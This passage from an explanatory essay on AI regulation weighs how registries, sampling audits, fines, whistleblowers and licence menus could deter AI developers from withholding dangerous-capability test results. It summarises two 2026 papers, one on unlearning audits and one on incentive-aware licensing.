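### Treating a gap as a failure

With a register or log, an auditor can treat a model as having crossed the danger threshold if the developer registered a test and hasn't produced a result by the deadline. The record removes most of the doubt that, in Dye's model, lets developers hide bad results.

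An AI developer whose test crashed can show the error log and run the test again, so the rule would be less harsh on it than on a drug company whose trial collapsed for innocent reasons. The deadline should allow time for that. A developer might respond by registering fewer tests, so the rule also needs a minimum list of tests. Even with that list, the rule can't cover a metric that was never entered in the record.

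### When withholding pays

All these tools raise the chance of catching a developer that withholds a result. Whether they deter it depends on what happens next. A developer that cares only about money will disclose if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from withholding

Suppose a developer gains $60 million by withholding a result and so avoiding a delay. If the only consequence is a fine capped at $1 million, as for a single violation in California, withholding is profitable even when detection is certain. A maximum fine on the European scale, 3% of turnover, would be $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. That fine would deter withholding if the chance of detection were above 5% (60/1,200).

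| Cost to the developer if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine | No chance is high enough |
| $120 million fine, a tenth of the European-scale maximum | Above 50% |
| $300 million: the $1 million fine plus a suspended release, lawsuits and lost customers | Above 20% |
| $1.2 billion fine | Above 5% |

Regulators seldom impose the largest fine they can, and the second row shows how much that matters. A daily fine can also be weak. At $10,000 a day, the figure in the clinical trials law, a developer would take more than 16 years to pay $60 million.

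The third row matters most in the United States, where fines are low. A regulator that can suspend a release, or an auditor that can publicly withdraw its report, may deter a developer far more than the fine. But these consequences are hard to predict. Customers may not care about a withheld test if the model works well for them, and a lawsuit usually requires that someone was harmed.

The gain may also be much larger than $60 million, which is only about half a day's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion. If withholding gained such a company $600 million, even the largest fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 50%.

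Reports from employees can add to the chance that sampling detects a hidden test. In the sampling example, checking 300 of 5,000 log entries gives a 6% chance of finding a single hidden test, just enough for the $1.2 billion fine to deter a developer who would gain $60 million by hiding it. If ten employees also know about the test, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the combined chance of detection rises to about 15%. A developer could lower this chance by telling fewer people, but that would make it hard to act on the result.

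The arithmetic covers the company as a whole, but an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date may gain from withholding metrics even when the company expects to lose, because shareholders pay the fine. This is the best argument for making whoever signs the statement personally liable for it.

### Announcing how much the auditor will inspect

An auditor can keep its choice of log entries secret and still tell the developer how many it will check. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the auditor should disclose that number, in the case of companies legally required to remove a person's data from a trained model. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so a company is tempted to remove the data less thoroughly.

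In their model, the auditor runs *m* independent tests and fines the company if any of them finds traces of the data. The chance of detection is 1 − e^(−*mε*), where *ε* measures how much influence the data still has. When *ε* is 0.1, the chance is 63% with ten tests and 86% with twenty. The auditor cares about both compliance and its budget, which is the expected fine minus the cost of the tests.

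Announcing *m* in advance never leaves the auditor worse off, by its own standards, than keeping it secret, because it could announce the number of tests it would have chosen in secret and the company would respond as before. The auditor can usually do better with a different number, since the company now reacts to the announcement. But compliance can get worse. An auditor that cares mostly about its budget announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company then removes the data less thoroughly.

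Announcing a low number of checks could encourage a developer to withhold AI results. Suppose hiding a single test would gain the developer $60 million and the fine is $1.2 billion. If the auditor announces that it will check 300 of the 5,000 entries, the chance of detection is 6% and the expected fine is $72 million, which deters the developer. If the auditor announces 200 checks, the chance falls to 4% and the expected fine to $48 million, so the developer can expect to profit from hiding the test. A regulator that can't afford enough inspections may do better not to announce the number.

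Lin and colleagues tried their model on a small classifier of handwritten digits, with a simulated auditor and company. They assume that the auditor knows which data should be gone, that the tests' errors are independent, and that the fine is fixed. The first assumption fails for metrics the auditor doesn't know about. Extra inspections help only if each might find the breach, and inspecting a log can't reveal a test that isn't in it.

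### Rules that keep non-compliant developers out

A regulator wouldn't need to search for breaches if non-compliant developers chose not to enter the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a rule can keep those developers out without also driving away compliant ones.

In the model, a developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the developer can earn, depending on evidence about how its AI system behaves. The rule works perfectly if non-compliant developers expect to earn no more than the fee under any licence, while every compliant developer expects to earn more than the fee under at least one.

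They prove that such a menu exists only if the non-compliant patterns of evidence form what they call a credal set, meaning a set that is closed and convex. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models must also count as non-compliant. "Closed" is a technical condition on boundary cases.

Checklists usually fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires a model to safely handle more than 85% of biology requests and more than 85% of hacking requests. Model A safely handles 80% of the biology requests and 100% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both break the rule. If the developer sends each request to A or B by coin toss, the service scores 90% on both and complies, although neither model has improved. Under any licence, the mixture earns the average of what A and B would earn, so a menu that keeps out A and B must also keep out the mixture, even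 though the mixture complies.

The regulator could exclude all such mixtures by requiring the two scores to add up to more than 185, but that would also exclude a single model that scores 90% on both. It could instead set a threshold for a weighted average of the scores, which satisfies the condition but lets a strong result on hacking make up for a weak one on biology. Neither option is attractive when each danger is serious on its own, so the regulator might prefer to keep the checklist and forbid mixing.

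The paper also tests licences on image classifiers that should recognise birds without relying on the background. The compliant classifier's licence rose to the maximum of 250, while the non-compliant classifier's licence did not earn back its fee of 15. This shows that the calculation works on real model outputs, but no developer made a decision in the experiment.

The theory assumes that developers know how their models behave, act rationally and can't tamper with the evidence. Regulators would also need the power to control what a developer earns, and the laws in California, New York and the European Union don't give them that power. If these assumptions hold, a developer gains nothing by hiding its own results on a metric in the rule, because its income depends on evidence about the model itself. But the regulator has to define that evidence in advance. If a model is dangerous in a way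 the rule doesn't measure, it counts as compliant, and its developer can profitably enter the market without disclosing what it knows.
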